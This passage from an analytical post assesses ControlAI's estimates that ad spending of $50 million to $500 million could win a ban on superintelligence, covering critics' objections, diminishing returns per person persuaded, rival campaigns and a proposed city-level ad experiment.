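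To have a 10% chance, a ban would need about a 68% chance of clearing each of the six barriers, given that it had cleared the earlier ones. At 50% each, its chance would be 1.6%. The fourth barrier alone looks hard, because only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue in October 2026, and data centres are a more familiar worry than superintelligence.

The post's original title included the 10% figure, and the writers changed the title after a critic objected that it made a guess look like an estimate. Another reader asked why the figure for $500 million was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. One of the post's three writers replied that two of them had separately made similar guesses, and that any model of public opinion ultimately relies on guesswork. Two people who planned the same campaign are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence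 that the guesses are right.

The critic has the stronger argument for anyone deciding whether to donate. A gut feeling is a reasonable way to state a belief, but donors can't tell from it whether $50 million is better spent this way or on something else. ControlAI could help by publishing forecasts for nearer goals, such as how many subscribers it will have in six months, and then reporting how they turned out.

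Another critic argued that raising awareness can backfire. Some people who heard that AI was dangerous went on to found AI companies, and governments that understand its power might race to build it. The reply was that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. Advertising data can't prove either case, but the objection affects the cost per person persuaded, because someone who concludes from an ad that their country must build superintelligence first counts against the number persuaded.

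### From $50 million to $500 million

In the worked example, the cost of persuading one person stays constant as the budget grows, as long as there are new people to reach. The US has roughly 265 million adults, and showing ten ads to each would cost about $66 million at $25 per thousand views. After that, extra money can only buy more ads for the same people, and each additional ad is probably less persuasive than the last.

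The table is based on the assumption that ten impressions produce an effect of one point and that doubling the effect takes four times as many impressions. The last column shows the cost of persuading one more person at each level of spending. All the figures are for opinion straight after the campaign.

| Spending on ads | Impressions | Effect | People persuaded | Average cost | Cost of one more |
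|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 10 each for 32 million people | 1 point | 320,000 | $25 | $25 |
| $50 million | 10 each for 200 million people | 1 point | 2 million | $25 | $25 |
| $500 million | 75 each for all adults | 2.7 points | 7.3 million | $69 | $137 |
| $1 billion | 151 each for all adults | 3.9 points | 10.3 million | $97 | $194 |

The estimates in the first two rows are probably too optimistic. A well-run campaign starts with the people who are easiest to persuade and cheapest to reach, so the cost of persuading each additional person should rise well before the campaign has reached everyone.

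Impressions may also become more expensive. Miotti and colleagues guess that spending 30 times as much on ads would buy 10 to 15 times as many impressions, doubling or tripling the price of each. Their worst-case guess is only four times as many impressions, at 7.5 times the price.

AdImpact's *Political Projection Report* projects $1.6 billion of political spending on Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X for the whole 2025–26 election cycle. Thirty times ControlAI's $16 million is $480 million, or 30% of that. Spending that much might not raise the price of reaching people in general by much, because political ads are a small part of the online ad market, but it would probably raise the price of reaching persuadable voters in a swing state in October.

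ControlAI's estimates imply steeply diminishing returns. It puts the chance of a ban at 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million a year. The first 10 percentage points cost $5 million a year each, and the next 20 cost $22.5 million a year each. Spending ten times as much triples the chance, which is almost the same relationship as in the table.

Returns may also increase with the size of the budget. If people forget a message they have seen only twice, a small budget spread thinly achieves nothing, while a larger one can show the message often enough for people to remember it. At very large budgets, people may hear about the issue from friends and start to treat it as a normal part of politics. Miotti and colleagues mention this effect, but they think that by $500 million a campaign would have run out of people whom ads alone can mobilise. They call trying to predict the net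 effect "a fool's errand".

They argue that their campaign needs less money than campaigns on other divisive issues, citing roughly $400 million spent on the 2024 fights over abortion and $220 million on a single California ballot measure on gig workers. In those fights each side had to match the other's spending, whereas almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. But people who don't want to die from superintelligence can still oppose a ban, arguing that the danger is remote or that a ban would hand the technology to China.

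Some groups already have the money to run rival ads. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes a campaign by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, whose group does not disclose its donors. If rival ads halved the effect of the $500 million campaign in the table, its average cost would rise from $69 to $137 per person persuaded.

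A donor considering $500 million could find out much of this for far less. ControlAI could randomly assign cities to get zero, 10 or 40 ad impressions per adult, then survey residents in every city a month later. If 40 impressions changed opinion no more than 10 did, the larger budget would mostly pay for repeat ads that persuaded few additional people.
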